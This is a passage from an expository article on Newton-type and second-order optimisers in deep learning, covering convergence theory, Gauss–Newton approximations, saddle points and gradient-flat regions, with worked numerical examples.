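# Do second-order optimisers reach quadratic convergence when training deep neural networks?

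## What does quadratic convergence mean, and what does Newton's method need to reach it?

Newton's method looks for the minimum of a smooth function. At each step it fits a quadratic function to the slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. Close enough to a well-behaved minimum of the original function, it converges quadratically, which means that each step roughly squares the error. An answer correct to three digits becomes correct to about six, then to about twelve. The usual methods for training neural networks use only the slope, and even near a well-behaved minimum they shrink the error by only a roughly constant factor per step. Second-order optimisers also use curvature, or an estimate of it. Whether they converge quadratically too depends on a handful of conditions set out in a theorem.

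A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. We write all $n$ of them as one vector $\theta$. The network computes an output from an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the desired one. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples, and training searches for a $\theta$ that makes $L(\theta)$ small.

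The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the vector of the $n$ first derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the simplest training method, gradient descent, moves the opposite way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where the small positive number $\alpha$ is the step size. The Hessian $H(\theta)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along $n$ perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the Hessian is positive definite and the loss curves upwards whichever way one moves.

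Both derivatives are averages over training examples. Full-batch derivatives use all the examples, while mini-batch derivatives use a random sample, which takes much less computation but adds noise. The classical theory of Newton's method assumes full-batch derivatives.

### The Newton step

For a small displacement $d$ from the current point $\theta_k$, Taylor's theorem gives a quadratic model of the loss:

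$$L(\theta_k + d) \approx L(\theta_k) + \nabla L(\theta_k)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H(\theta_k)\, d.$$

The gradient of the right-hand side with respect to $d$ is $\nabla L(\theta_k) + H(\theta_k)d$. Setting it to zero gives a system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, and solving the system gives the Newton step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - H(\theta_k)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_k).$$

Newton's method steps to the minimum of its quadratic model when the Hessian is positive definite. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the same formula can lead towards a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

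With one parameter, the Newton step is the slope divided by the curvature. With many parameters, the method divides the slope along each of the Hessian's perpendicular directions by the curvature in that direction. Gradient descent uses a single $\alpha$ for all of them, which must be small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it moves slowly along the flat ones. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, attributes most of gradient descent's slowness to this spread of curvatures.

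A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the optimiser takes a step. Newton's preconditioner is the inverse Hessian, and gradient descent's is the identity matrix. Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Hessians, preconditioning, and Newton's method* (2024), show that because Newton's method uses the inverse Hessian, stretching or mixing the coordinates by an invertible linear map transforms its iterates by exactly the same map. Gradient descent lacks this property, so changing units alone can make it much slower.

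Practical methods usually also add damping, a positive multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, and use $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$. This raises every eigenvalue of $H$ by $\lambda$. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible and keeps the steps short. A very large $\lambda$ turns the method into gradient descent with step size $1/\lambda$. Farina, and Davenport and Romberg in their Georgia Tech notes, instead use "damped" for an ordinary Newton step multiplied by a number that may be below one.

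### Three rates of convergence

The standard definitions of convergence rates describe how $e_k$, the distance between the $k$-th iterate and the minimum $\theta^*$, behaves once $k$ is large (Chen, 2023, *Basic Newton's Method*).

Convergence is linear if $e_{k+1} \le r\,e_k$ for some fixed $r$ below one. The sequence 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on is an example. Convergence is superlinear if the ratio $e_{k+1}/e_k$ itself tends to zero. The sequence $1/k!$ does this, since its successive ratios are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Convergence is quadratic if there is a constant $C$ with

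$$e_{k+1} \le C\,e_k^2.$$

A method that halves the error at each step needs 50 steps to reduce an error of 0.1 to $10^{-16}$. A quadratically convergent method with $C = 1$ needs four, because the exponent doubles at each step: $10^{-1}, 10^{-2}, 10^{-4}, 10^{-8}, 10^{-16}$. According to Chen, about six Newton steps are usually enough for very high accuracy once the fast phase has begun.

The constant $C$ matters too. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by $C$ gives $Ce_{k+1} \le (Ce_k)^2$, so the error is guaranteed to shrink only when $Ce_k$ is already below one. With $C = 1000$, the error must be under 0.001.

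"Quadratic" here describes the rate of convergence, not the shape of the loss. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, the local model is exact, so Newton's method reaches the minimum in one step, while gradient descent generally converges only linearly.

A method can use curvature and still not converge quadratically. Ye gives two examples. The BFGS method (after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno) estimates the Hessian from successive gradients and converges superlinearly near a good minimum. L-BFGS, a variant that saves memory by keeping information from only the last few steps, converges linearly.

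### The local theorem and its proof

The theorem behind Newton's reputation needs two numbers. The first, $\mu > 0$, is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum $\theta^*$. The second, $M$, limits how quickly the Hessian can change: moving a distance $s$ changes it by at most $Ms$, measured as the largest amount by which the difference of the two matrices can stretch a unit vector. A Hessian with such a bound is Lipschitz continuous. In Farina's version, if the starting point satisfies $e_0 \le \mu/(2M)$, then at every step

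$$e_{k+1} \le \frac{M}{\mu}\,e_k^2.$$

The proof is short. Let $v_k = \theta_k - \theta^*$ be the error as a vector, so that $e_k$ is its length. Subtracting $\theta^*$ from both sides of the Newton update gives

$$v_{k+1} = H(\theta_k)^{-1}\big[H(\theta_k)v_k - \nabla L(\theta_k)\big].$$

The gradient is zero at $\theta^*$, so the gradient at $\theta_k$ is the accumulated effect of the Hessian along the straight line between them:

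$$\nabla L(\theta_k) = \int_0^1 H(\theta^* + t v_k)\,v_k\,dt.$$

The square bracket therefore contains the differences between the Hessian at $\theta_k$ and the Hessians at points on that line. At position $t$ the two points are $(1-t)e_k$ apart, so the two Hessians differ by at most $M(1-t)e_k$. Each difference multiplies $v_k$, which has length $e_k$, so the product is at most $M(1-t)e_k^2$. Integrating over $t$ bounds the bracket by $\tfrac{1}{2}Me_k^2$.

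Within a distance $\mu/(2M)$ of the minimum, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least $\mu/2$, so its inverse stretches a vector by at most $2/\mu$. Multiplying this by the earlier bound shows that the next error is at most $(M/\mu)e_k^2$. Within this distance, that is at most half of $e_k$, so the iterates stay in the region where the argument holds.

Ye and Chen both prove that the length of the gradient also shrinks quadratically. This is useful for experiments because people training a network don't know $\theta^*$, but they can measure the gradient if they can compute full-batch derivatives.

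### A worked example

Take a loss with a single parameter, $f(x) = x - \ln x$ for $x > 0$. Its slope is $1 - 1/x$, which is zero at $x = 1$, and its curvature is $1/x^2$. The Newton update is

$$x - \frac{1 - 1/x}{1/x^2} = 2x - x^2.$$

The new error is $1 - (2x - x^2) = (1-x)^2$, exactly the square of the old one. This agrees with the one-dimensional formula for the limiting constant in Overton's *Quadratic Convergence of Newton's Method* (2017), which gives $C = 1$ for this function.

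Gradient descent with step size 0.5 is a fair comparison, but from $x = 0.5$ it happens to land exactly on the minimum in one step. The table therefore starts it from $x = 1.5$, which is equally far from the minimum. Newton's method has errors of the same size from either start.

| Step | Newton's method | Gradient descent, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.208 |
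| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.000015 | 0.068 |

Close to the minimum, gradient descent roughly halves its error at each step. It needs 17 steps to get below the error that Newton's method reaches in four.

From $x = 2.5$, the Newton update gives $5 - 6.25 = -1.25$, where the logarithm is undefined, so the method fails at its first step. The theorem guarantees convergence only near the minimum, and its range is conservative. For this function, it covers starting points within about 0.15 of the minimum, although the method succeeds from anywhere between 0 and 2.

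Newton's method can diverge even when the function's domain has no edge, as Farina's example shows. The function $\log(e^{2x} + e^{-2x})$ is smooth, defined everywhere and curved upwards at every point, with its minimum at 0. From $x = 0.5$, Newton's method is within $10^{-12}$ of the minimum after five steps. From $x = 0.7$, it jumps to $-1.35$, then to 26.1, then to about $-3 \times 10^{44}$. Far from the minimum the function is nearly straight, so Newton's method divides by a tiny curvature and takes an enormous step. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 converges steadily from both starting points.

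### Kantorovich's condition

The local theorem has an awkward feature: to check that a start is close enough, one must already know where the minimum is. In 1948 Leonid Kantorovich published a theorem that avoids this by relying on quantities at and around the starting point. Ferreira and Svaiter (2012), in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*, give a simplified proof. Let $b$ be the length of the first Newton step. Let $K$ bound how fast the Hessian changes nearby, after multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian at the start. The condition is

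$$2bK \le 1.$$

The inequality requires the first step to be short compared with the distance over which the curvature changes appreciably. If the bound $K$ holds on a large enough ball around the start, the theorem proves, rather than assumes, that the ball contains a point of zero gradient, and it guarantees that Newton's method converges to that point. If the Hessian at the start is positive definite and the inequality is strict, the point is a minimum.

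Strict inequality gives quadratic convergence. With exact equality, the theorem guarantees only that each step at least halves the error, which is a linear rate. In that case the Hessian can become singular (lose its inverse) at the solution, and the error may then only halve at each step.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For $x - \ln x$ started at 0.9, the first step has length 0.09. Taking the region $x \ge 0.75$ gives $K \approx 3.84$, so $2bK \approx 0.69$ and the condition holds. From 0.5, the first step has length 0.25 and the relevant ball reaches down to 0.25 or lower. $K$ is then at least 32 and $2bK$ at least 16, so the condition fails, but the table shows that the method still converges from there.

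### What has to hold

The quadratic rate rests on five conditions, and each fails in its own way.

1. The method starts near a minimum. Otherwise the iterates can diverge, as they do from 0.7 in Farina's example.
2. The Hessian at that minimum is positive definite. On $f(x) = x^4$ the curvature vanishes at the minimum, and Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, point out that Newton's method then converges only linearly. Each step removes just a third of the error.
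3. The Hessian changes smoothly, in the Lipschitz sense. If it is merely continuous, the rate is still superlinear, as *Testing and non-linear preconditioning of the proximal point method* (2017) shows, but the squaring is no longer guaranteed.
4. The derivatives are exact. An error of size $\delta$ in the gradient can shift the next iterate by about $\delta/\mu$ near the minimum. If $\delta$ does not shrink from step to step, neither does this shift, and progress stalls at about that distance.
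5. The method solves the linear system exactly. A solver that always leaves, say, one per cent of the system unsolved generally reduces the rate to linear. Direct solution takes time proportional to $n^3$, which Ye calls intractable once $n$ is in the millions.

Preconditioners other than the inverse Hessian raise a related problem. Suppose a method multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix $P$. Near the minimum its error vector then obeys

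$$v_{k+1} \approx \big(I - P\,H(\theta^*)\big)\,v_k.$$

The bracket vanishes when $P = H(\theta^*)^{-1}$, leaving only the squared term. For any other fixed $P$, the bracket is a fixed nonzero matrix and convergence is in general linear. It may still be very fast if $P$ is close to the inverse Hessian, because the bracket is then small. For convergence to be faster than linear, $P$ has to approach the inverse Hessian during training, at least along the directions in which the method moves.

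Constant damping is an example of this. Each step multiplies the error in the worst direction by $\lambda/(\mu + \lambda)$, so with $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ the error falls about elevenfold per step, and this rate never improves. The method recovers the quadratic rate only if $\lambda$ falls to zero at least as fast as the error.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Most second-order optimisers for neural networks do not aim at the Hessian itself. They start from a part of it that is easier to handle. The training loss is a composition: the parameters determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Let $z(\theta)$ be the list of outputs on all the training examples, $J$ the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\ell(z)$ the loss as a function of the outputs. Differentiating twice with the chain rule splits the Hessian in two:

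$$H = J^\top \nabla^2\ell\, J \;+\; \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla^2 z_i.$$

The first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. The second term contains the curvature of the network, and *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls it the "non-convex contribution".

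The advantage of $G$ is that it has no negative curvature when $\ell$ is convex in the outputs, because $v^\top G v = (Jv)^\top \nabla^2\ell\,(Jv) \ge 0$ for any vector $v$. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states this as a proposition that holds for any network. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, are both convex in the outputs. With these losses, all the negative curvature in the Hessian therefore comes from the second term, which $G$ omits. $G$ can still have zero eigenvalues, so methods that invert it usually add damping.

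What the omission does to the rate depends on how well the model fits at the solution. With squared error, the factor $\partial\ell/\partial z_i$ is proportional to the residual, the gap between the output and its target. If every residual is zero, the second term vanishes and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) notes that the Gauss–Newton matrix then equals the Hessian. Ferreira, Gonçalves and Oliveira (2010), in *Local convergence analysis of Gauss-Newton's method under majorant condition*, prove a bound of the form

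$$e_{k+1} \le A\,e_k^2 + B\,c\,e_k,$$

where $c$ is the length of the vector of residuals at the solution and $A$ and $B$ do not depend on the step. When $c = 0$, only the squared term is left and the method converges quadratically. When $c$ is small the convergence is linear, and when $c$ is large the method may not converge even from nearby.

A problem with two residuals illustrates all three cases. Let the residuals be $x$ and $c + x^2/2$, with $c \ge 0$, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. The minimum is at $x = 0$, where the true curvature is $1 + c$ but the Gauss–Newton value is 1. Near the minimum, each Gauss–Newton step multiplies the error by about $-c$. When $c = 0$, this linear term disappears. With $c = 0.1$ the error falls tenfold per step, and with $c = 0.5$ it halves. With $c = 2$ the error doubles, so Gauss–Newton moves away from the minimum, while Newton's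 method would still converge at its usual fast rate.

An almost perfect fit to the training data does not guarantee quadratic convergence. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier measurements in which the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian closely tracks the whole Hessian during training, and gives this as the reason most second-order methods approximate the Gauss–Newton part. But the two may still differ at the solution, and any gap there leaves a linear term in the error. The proof by Ferreira and colleagues also requires $J$ to have full column rank, which is impossible for a network with more parameters than residuals, even though such a network fits its data easily.

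## What does Newton's method do near saddle points and far from a minimum?

The local theorem covers only starting points close to a minimum. Training starts from random parameters, usually far from any minimum, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues along the way. The Newton step still leads to the point where the quadratic model has zero gradient, but that point need not be a minimum of the model. It is a saddle if the model curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and a maximum if the model curves downwards in all directions.

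### Three methods beside a saddle

A critical point is a point of zero gradient, whatever the curvature there. Take a critical point $\theta^*$ whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, and let $v = \theta - \theta^*$. Close to $\theta^*$ the gradient is approximately $H(\theta^*)v$, so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ the slope is $\lambda$ times the displacement. (The previous section used $\lambda$ for damping. Here $\lambda$ is always an eigenvalue, and $\rho$ is the damping.)

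Gradient descent with step size $\tau$ multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by $1 - \tau\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Newton's method divides the slope by $\lambda$ first, so the eigenvalue cancels and the factor is $1 - \tau$ in every direction. This helps near a minimum because no direction converges more slowly than the others, but it also cancels the sign of the negative eigenvalues that would otherwise push the iterates away from a saddle.

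Saddle-free Newton divides by $|\lambda|$ instead. It replaces $H$ by $|H|$, the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Lascu and Suzuki (2026), in *Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton*, set the three factors side by side:

| Method | Factor per step | Where $\lambda > 0$ | Where $\lambda < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1 - \tau\lambda$ | shrinks, if $\tau\lambda < 2$ | grows, slowly if $\lambda$ is small |
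| Newton | $1 - \tau$ | shrinks, if $\tau < 2$ | shrinks, if $\tau < 2$ |
| Saddle-free Newton | $1 - \tau\lambda/\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | $1 - \tau$ | $1 + \tau$ |

The function $f(x, y) = x^2 - y^2$ has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalue 2 along $x$ and $-2$ along $y$. It has no minimum, so a good method should send $x$ to zero and $y$ to infinity. Suppose gradient descent, Newton's method and saddle-free Newton all start at $(1, 0.1)$, with step size 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.5 for the other two. At each step, gradient descent multiplies $x$ by 0.8 and $y$ by 1.2. Newton's method halves both, while saddle-free Newton halves $x$ and multiplies $y$ by 1.5.

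| Step | Gradient descent | Newton | Saddle-free Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.12) | (0.5, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.15) |
| 5 | (0.33, 0.25) | (0.031, 0.0031) | (0.031, 0.76) |
| 10 | (0.11, 0.62) | (0.001, 0.0001) | (0.001, 5.8) |

With $\tau = 1$, Newton's method reaches the saddle in one step from any point in the plane, even if that step increases $f$. For example, a step from $(0.1, 1)$ raises $f$ from $-0.99$ to 0.

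This example favours gradient descent because the two curvatures have the same size. With step size 0.25, it would take exactly the steps in the last column. Gradient descent is much slower than saddle-free Newton when the negative curvature is weak. On $x^2 - 0.01y^2$, the second eigenvalue is $-0.02$, so gradient descent with step size 0.1 multiplies $y$ by only 1.002 per step and takes over 1,100 steps to move ten times further from the saddle. Saddle-free Newton still multiplies $y$ by 1.5 per step and takes six steps.

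Newton's method also converges quadratically to saddle points. The proof of the local theorem used positive eigenvalues only to bound the inverse Hessian, so it still holds if $\mu$ is the smallest absolute value of an eigenvalue. A run that squares its gradient norm at every step is therefore converging to a critical point, which may not be a minimum. Chemists search for saddles deliberately because they mark the transition states of reactions. In *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026) build a method that climbs along the negative-curvature directions and descends along the others, and prove that it converges superlinearly to saddles with invertible Hessians.

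### The argument that saddles dominate

How much this matters for training depends on how many saddle points a network's loss has. In the usual reference, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that the main obstacle in high dimensions is saddle points, rather than the high-loss local minima many had assumed.

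Their theory came largely from statistical physics. In 2007 Bray and Dean studied random smooth functions of many variables, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They compared the height of each critical point with its index, the fraction of Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. In high dimensions, almost all critical points lie close to a single curve along which the index increases with height. The probability of one lying far from the curve falls exponentially with the number of variables. Minima have index zero, so nearly all of them sit at the low end of the curve, close in height to the global minimum, and critical points much higher up are almost certainly saddles.

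Random matrix theory helps explain why saddle points are common in high dimensions. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow a semicircular distribution centred on zero. At a critical point of these random functions, the Hessian's eigenvalues have a distribution of the same shape but with a shifted centre. At the global minimum, the centre is far enough to the right that every eigenvalue is positive. At critical points where the function's value is higher, the centre is further left, so more eigenvalues are negative and many others are near zero. With a single variable, a critical point is nearly always a minimum or a maximum, but with thousands of variables this would require all the eigenvalues to have the same sign.

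A neural network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small networks. They shrank the images in two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), to 10 by 10 pixels so that exact Hessians were feasible to compute. They then searched for critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to them. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from slightly perturbed points along training runs and half from random weights. The points they found lay along a rising curve of loss against index. The eigenvalues shifted left as the loss rose, but they did not follow the semicircle and had a large peak at zero. Dauphin and colleagues interpreted the peak as a sign of plateaus around the critical points. It also indicates nearly singular Hessians, which make a Newton search unreliable.

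### Saddle-free Newton and its scalable versions

The same paper proposed saddle-free Newton as the remedy. Taking absolute values of eigenvalues was an old idea in optimisation, but it had lacked a justification away from critical points, where the factors above mean little. Dauphin and colleagues supplied one. Suppose the method minimises only the linear model of the loss, but stays where the linear and quadratic models differ by at most some $\Delta$. For a step $d$ that difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}|d^\top H d|$, and $d^\top |H| d$ bounds $|d^\top H d|$ from above. Minimising the linear model under the simpler bound gives a step proportional to

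$$-|H|^{-1}\nabla L.$$

Saddle-free Newton replaces the Hessian $H$ with $|H|$, which has the same eigenvectors but takes the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Along each eigenvector, the sign of the gradient sets the direction of the step, and the curvature only scales its length. Where the Hessian is positive definite, $|H| = H$ and the full step is the same as Newton's, so the exact method keeps the quadratic rate near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

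Dauphin and colleagues compared exact saddle-free Newton with damped Newton and mini-batch gradient descent on the shrunken images. All three reached similar training errors on the smallest network, but saddle-free Newton reached clearly lower errors than the other two as the networks grew.

The exact saddle-free Newton method needs all the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are infeasible to compute for a large network. The scalable version runs the Lanczos process, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to find the directions of largest curvature, positive or negative. It then takes the saddle-free step within the small subspace those directions span.

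Dauphin and colleagues used 500 of them on an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Stochastic gradient descent had stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton continued from there and lowered the error to 0.57. The previous best, from an earlier curvature-based method, was 0.69. Saddle-free Newton also lowered the error on a small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time, again after gradient descent had stalled, while a damped Newton variant helped little.

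These results measure final error on old benchmarks, and the learning curves show progress per pass over the data, not per unit of computing time. The subspace version also does not keep the quadratic rate, because a step confined to 500 directions leaves the error in all the others unchanged.

Lascu and Suzuki's method instead smooths the absolute value, replacing $|H|^{-1}$ with $(H^2 + \beta I)^{-1/2}$ for a small positive $\beta$. This matrix exists even when $H$ is singular, and the factor becomes $1 - \tau\lambda/\sqrt{\lambda^2 + \beta}$. They developed the method for optimisation over probability distributions, a setting that includes idealised, infinitely wide networks. The part of its step bound due to saddles of negative curvature $\delta$ scales as about $\delta^{-3}$, compared with about $\delta^{-4}$ for an earlier first-order method.

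Near a minimum, the smoothing slows convergence from quadratic to linear, as constant damping does. With $\tau = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, each step shrinks the error by a factor of about 200. Where positive eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero, Lascu and Suzuki cannot prove even a single linear rate that holds in all directions.

### Exact Newton on a torus and on small networks

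Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, tested how often Newton's method ends at a saddle. His first problem has two parameters, so every critical point is visible. The parameters are angles that locate a point on the surface of a ring (a torus) stretched by a factor of 1.2 along one axis. The loss is the squared distance from that point to the centre of the hole.

A point on the torus is critical when the line from the centre meets the surface at a right angle. There are eight such points, where the two axes of the torus cross its inner and outer edges. The two inner crossings on the short axis, 0.65 from the centre, are minima. The two outer crossings on the long axis, 1.62 from the centre, are maxima. The other four are saddles. From random starting angles, Newton's method ended at points of all three kinds, with no bias toward minima. When Rowan repeated the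 problem with BFGS and with saddle-free Newton, all 15 plotted runs of each method ended at one of the two minima.

BFGS succeeds here because it keeps its estimate of the Hessian positive definite even where the true Hessian is not, so its direction always points downhill. Rowan concludes that such methods work on neural networks because they do not reproduce the true Hessian.

He then trained small networks. The first had two hidden layers of ten units, with 140 parameters in all, and had to fit the curve $2\sin(4\pi x)$ between 0 and 1. In nine runs out of ten, Newton's method converged to a network whose output was zero everywhere.

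The structure of the network explains why such a point is critical. The output is a weighted sum of ten functions $h_j(x)$ computed by the last hidden layer:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} c_j\, h_j(x).$$

Suppose all the weights $c_j$ are zero. Changing a parameter inside $h_j$ then has no effect on the output, so the gradient for all the inner parameters is zero. The gradient for $c_j$ is, up to sign, the integral of $h_j$ times the target curve, so it is also zero if the two are orthogonal, meaning that this integral is zero. A constant function is orthogonal to $\sin(4\pi x)$ on this interval, and in the run that Rowan shows, nine of the ten functions had become constant. The Hessian there had mostly near-zero eigenvalues, and the rest were about evenly positive and negative, so the point was a saddle. Adam, a standard first-order optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using averages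 of past gradients, fitted the curve with the same network.

Changing the network did not cure the problem:

| Network and task | Runs ending at the zero solution |
|---|---|
| Standard network, curve fitting | 9 of 10 |
| Sine functions in the hidden units | 4 of 5 |
| Sines and cosines of $x$ as inputs | about half; most others did not converge |
| Network trained to satisfy a differential equation | 5 of 5 |

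In the last test, on a two-dimensional differential equation, Newton's method again found the zero solution, while Adam brought the loss close to zero. Rowan never saw a network end at a maximum. As a rough check on why saddles are so common, he drew 100,000 random symmetric 140-by-140 matrices and found none whose eigenvalues all had the same sign.

The details of the update limit what the network runs can show. Rowan did not take pure Newton steps on the networks. In the first task he added damping $\rho = 0.05$ to the Hessian and used a step size of 0.05, which gives the factor

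$$1 - \frac{\tau\lambda}{\lambda + \rho}.$$

For $\lambda = -0.02$ this is 1.03, so the damped method moves away from the saddle. For $\lambda = -0.1$ it is 0.9, so the method moves towards it. Damping protects against saddles only when it exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue, which a small fixed value does not ensure. The short steps also rule out fast convergence, since even near an ideal minimum the error would fall by at most 5 per cent per step. The runs are therefore evidence of where Newton's method goes, but not of how quickly it converges. Rowan tried BFGS and saddle-free Newton only on the torus, so his evidence that they avoid the zero solution on a network is indirect.

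### Gradient descent rarely ends at a saddle

A loss full of saddles would be a good reason to distrust exact Newton steps, but saddles would not necessarily hold back the methods people normally use. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle, one whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The theorem assumes a random start and a fixed step size below $1/L$, where $L$ here bounds how fast the gradient changes.

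On $x^2 - y^2$, any nonzero $y$ grows with each step, so gradient descent reaches the origin only if it starts exactly on the line $y = 0$, which has probability zero for a random start. Lee and colleagues extend this to general smooth functions. They use a theorem from dynamical systems which shows that, near a strict saddle, the points from which the iterates stay close and converge lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and therefore with zero volume. The starting points that lead to the saddle are those that reach this surface after some number of steps. With a step size below $1/L$, the gradient-descent map has a smooth inverse, so tracing the surface back through any number of steps still gives a set of zero volume.

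Later papers extended the result. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers non-isolated critical points, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several other first-order methods. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that mini-batch gradient descent avoids strict saddles with probability one.

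None of this limits how long gradient descent takes to escape. Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* that the escape time grows like $(1/\delta)\ln(1/d_0)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the negative curvature and $d_0$ is the starting distance from the saddle. On $x^2 - 0.01y^2$ with step size 0.1, gradient descent takes about 6,900 steps to raise $y$ from one millionth to 1. From the worst starting points, the time to reach a minimum can be exponential. So a weaker version of the original claim holds, that saddles can slow gradient descent a great deal even if they do not trap it.

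Mudrik and colleagues propose removing the delay by adding a penalty on negative Hessian eigenvalues to the loss, so that the original saddles are no longer critical points. Each step then requires computing all the eigenvalues, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. This makes the method infeasible for all but small networks unless a faster approximation replaces the full calculation.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues also requires the saddle to be strict, but deep networks have some saddles that are not. A toy network with one weight per layer, an input of 1 and a target of 1 shows how they arise. With two layers, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, and the negative eigenvalue makes this saddle strict. With three layers, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(abc - 1)^2$. At the origin the gradient and every second derivative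 are zero, so the Hessian doesn't show that the loss falls if all three weights increase together.

A non-strict saddle can trap gradient descent. The function $x^2 + y^3$ has one at the origin, since it falls without limit as $y$ becomes more negative. Gradient descent converges slowly to the saddle from small positive $y$, so about half of all nearby starting points end up there. Newton's method does worse because it halves $y$ at each step whatever its sign, so it climbs back to the origin even when it starts on the downhill side.

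### Points that only look critical

The saddle argument relies on measurements from Newton-type searches for the critical points of network losses. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) examined these methods and found that most searches in its main experiment did not end at critical points.

Newton's method can fail at points that Frye and colleagues call gradient-flat, where the gradient $g$ is not zero but $Hg = 0$. The gradient does not change, to first order, along its own direction, so the quadratic model has no point of zero gradient for Newton's method to step to. For example, the loss $\tfrac14x^4 - 3x^2 + 9x$ (the one-variable part of one of their examples) has its only critical point at $x = -3$, but at $x = \sqrt2$ the curvature is zero and the slope is still 3.3. The gradient norm has a local minimum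 at $\sqrt2$, so a search that tries to shrink the norm can settle there. If the slope was much steeper at the start of the search, the final norm may look close enough to zero for the point to be mistaken for a critical point.

Frye and colleagues first checked their search method on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points have known formulas. It worked as the theory predicts, with a slow phase followed by a short superlinear one. When they put nonlinear units into the same architecture and kept the same data, no run converged superlinearly, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger.

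Their main experiment used an autoencoder with two hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Of 100 searches of 500 iterations each, 14 reached a squared gradient norm below $10^{-10}$ and so probably found a critical point, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58 ended in neither. Ninety-nine of the searches passed through a point where at least half the gradient lay in directions with almost no curvature.

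When Frye and colleagues plotted loss against index at the flattest points of each search, they saw the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, though most of these points were not critical. The curve is therefore weak evidence about critical points. Dauphin and colleagues gave no threshold for the gradient norm in their searches, and their saddle-free optimiser appears to have stopped at a norm of about 1. The measurements that seemed to confirm the theory for networks may largely describe points that are not critical. The stalled training runs are also ambiguous, since gradient descent would stall in a flat region as well as at a saddle. None of this shows that saddles are rare, and the theory for random functions stands.

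The few points that Frye and colleagues accepted as critical had a small but nonzero index, and the loss at those points equalled that of a network with all its parameters set to zero. This fits Rowan's finding five years later, on different tasks, that Newton's method tends to end at parameters where the network outputs zero.

Flat regions also hurt second-order training. When the gradient lies mostly in directions of very low curvature, dividing by that curvature gives very large steps, and the quadratic model is least accurate where the steps are longest. Frye and colleagues suggest this is one reason cruder approximations to the Hessian often train networks better than the exact matrix, apart from the computation they save. They tested only very small networks, but expect larger ones to have more flat regions because Hessians tend to become more singular as parameters are added.

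### Making Newton's method safe from any start

Optimisation researchers have had remedies for these failures for decades. All of them compare the quadratic model with the actual loss, and shorten the step or change its direction when the two differ.

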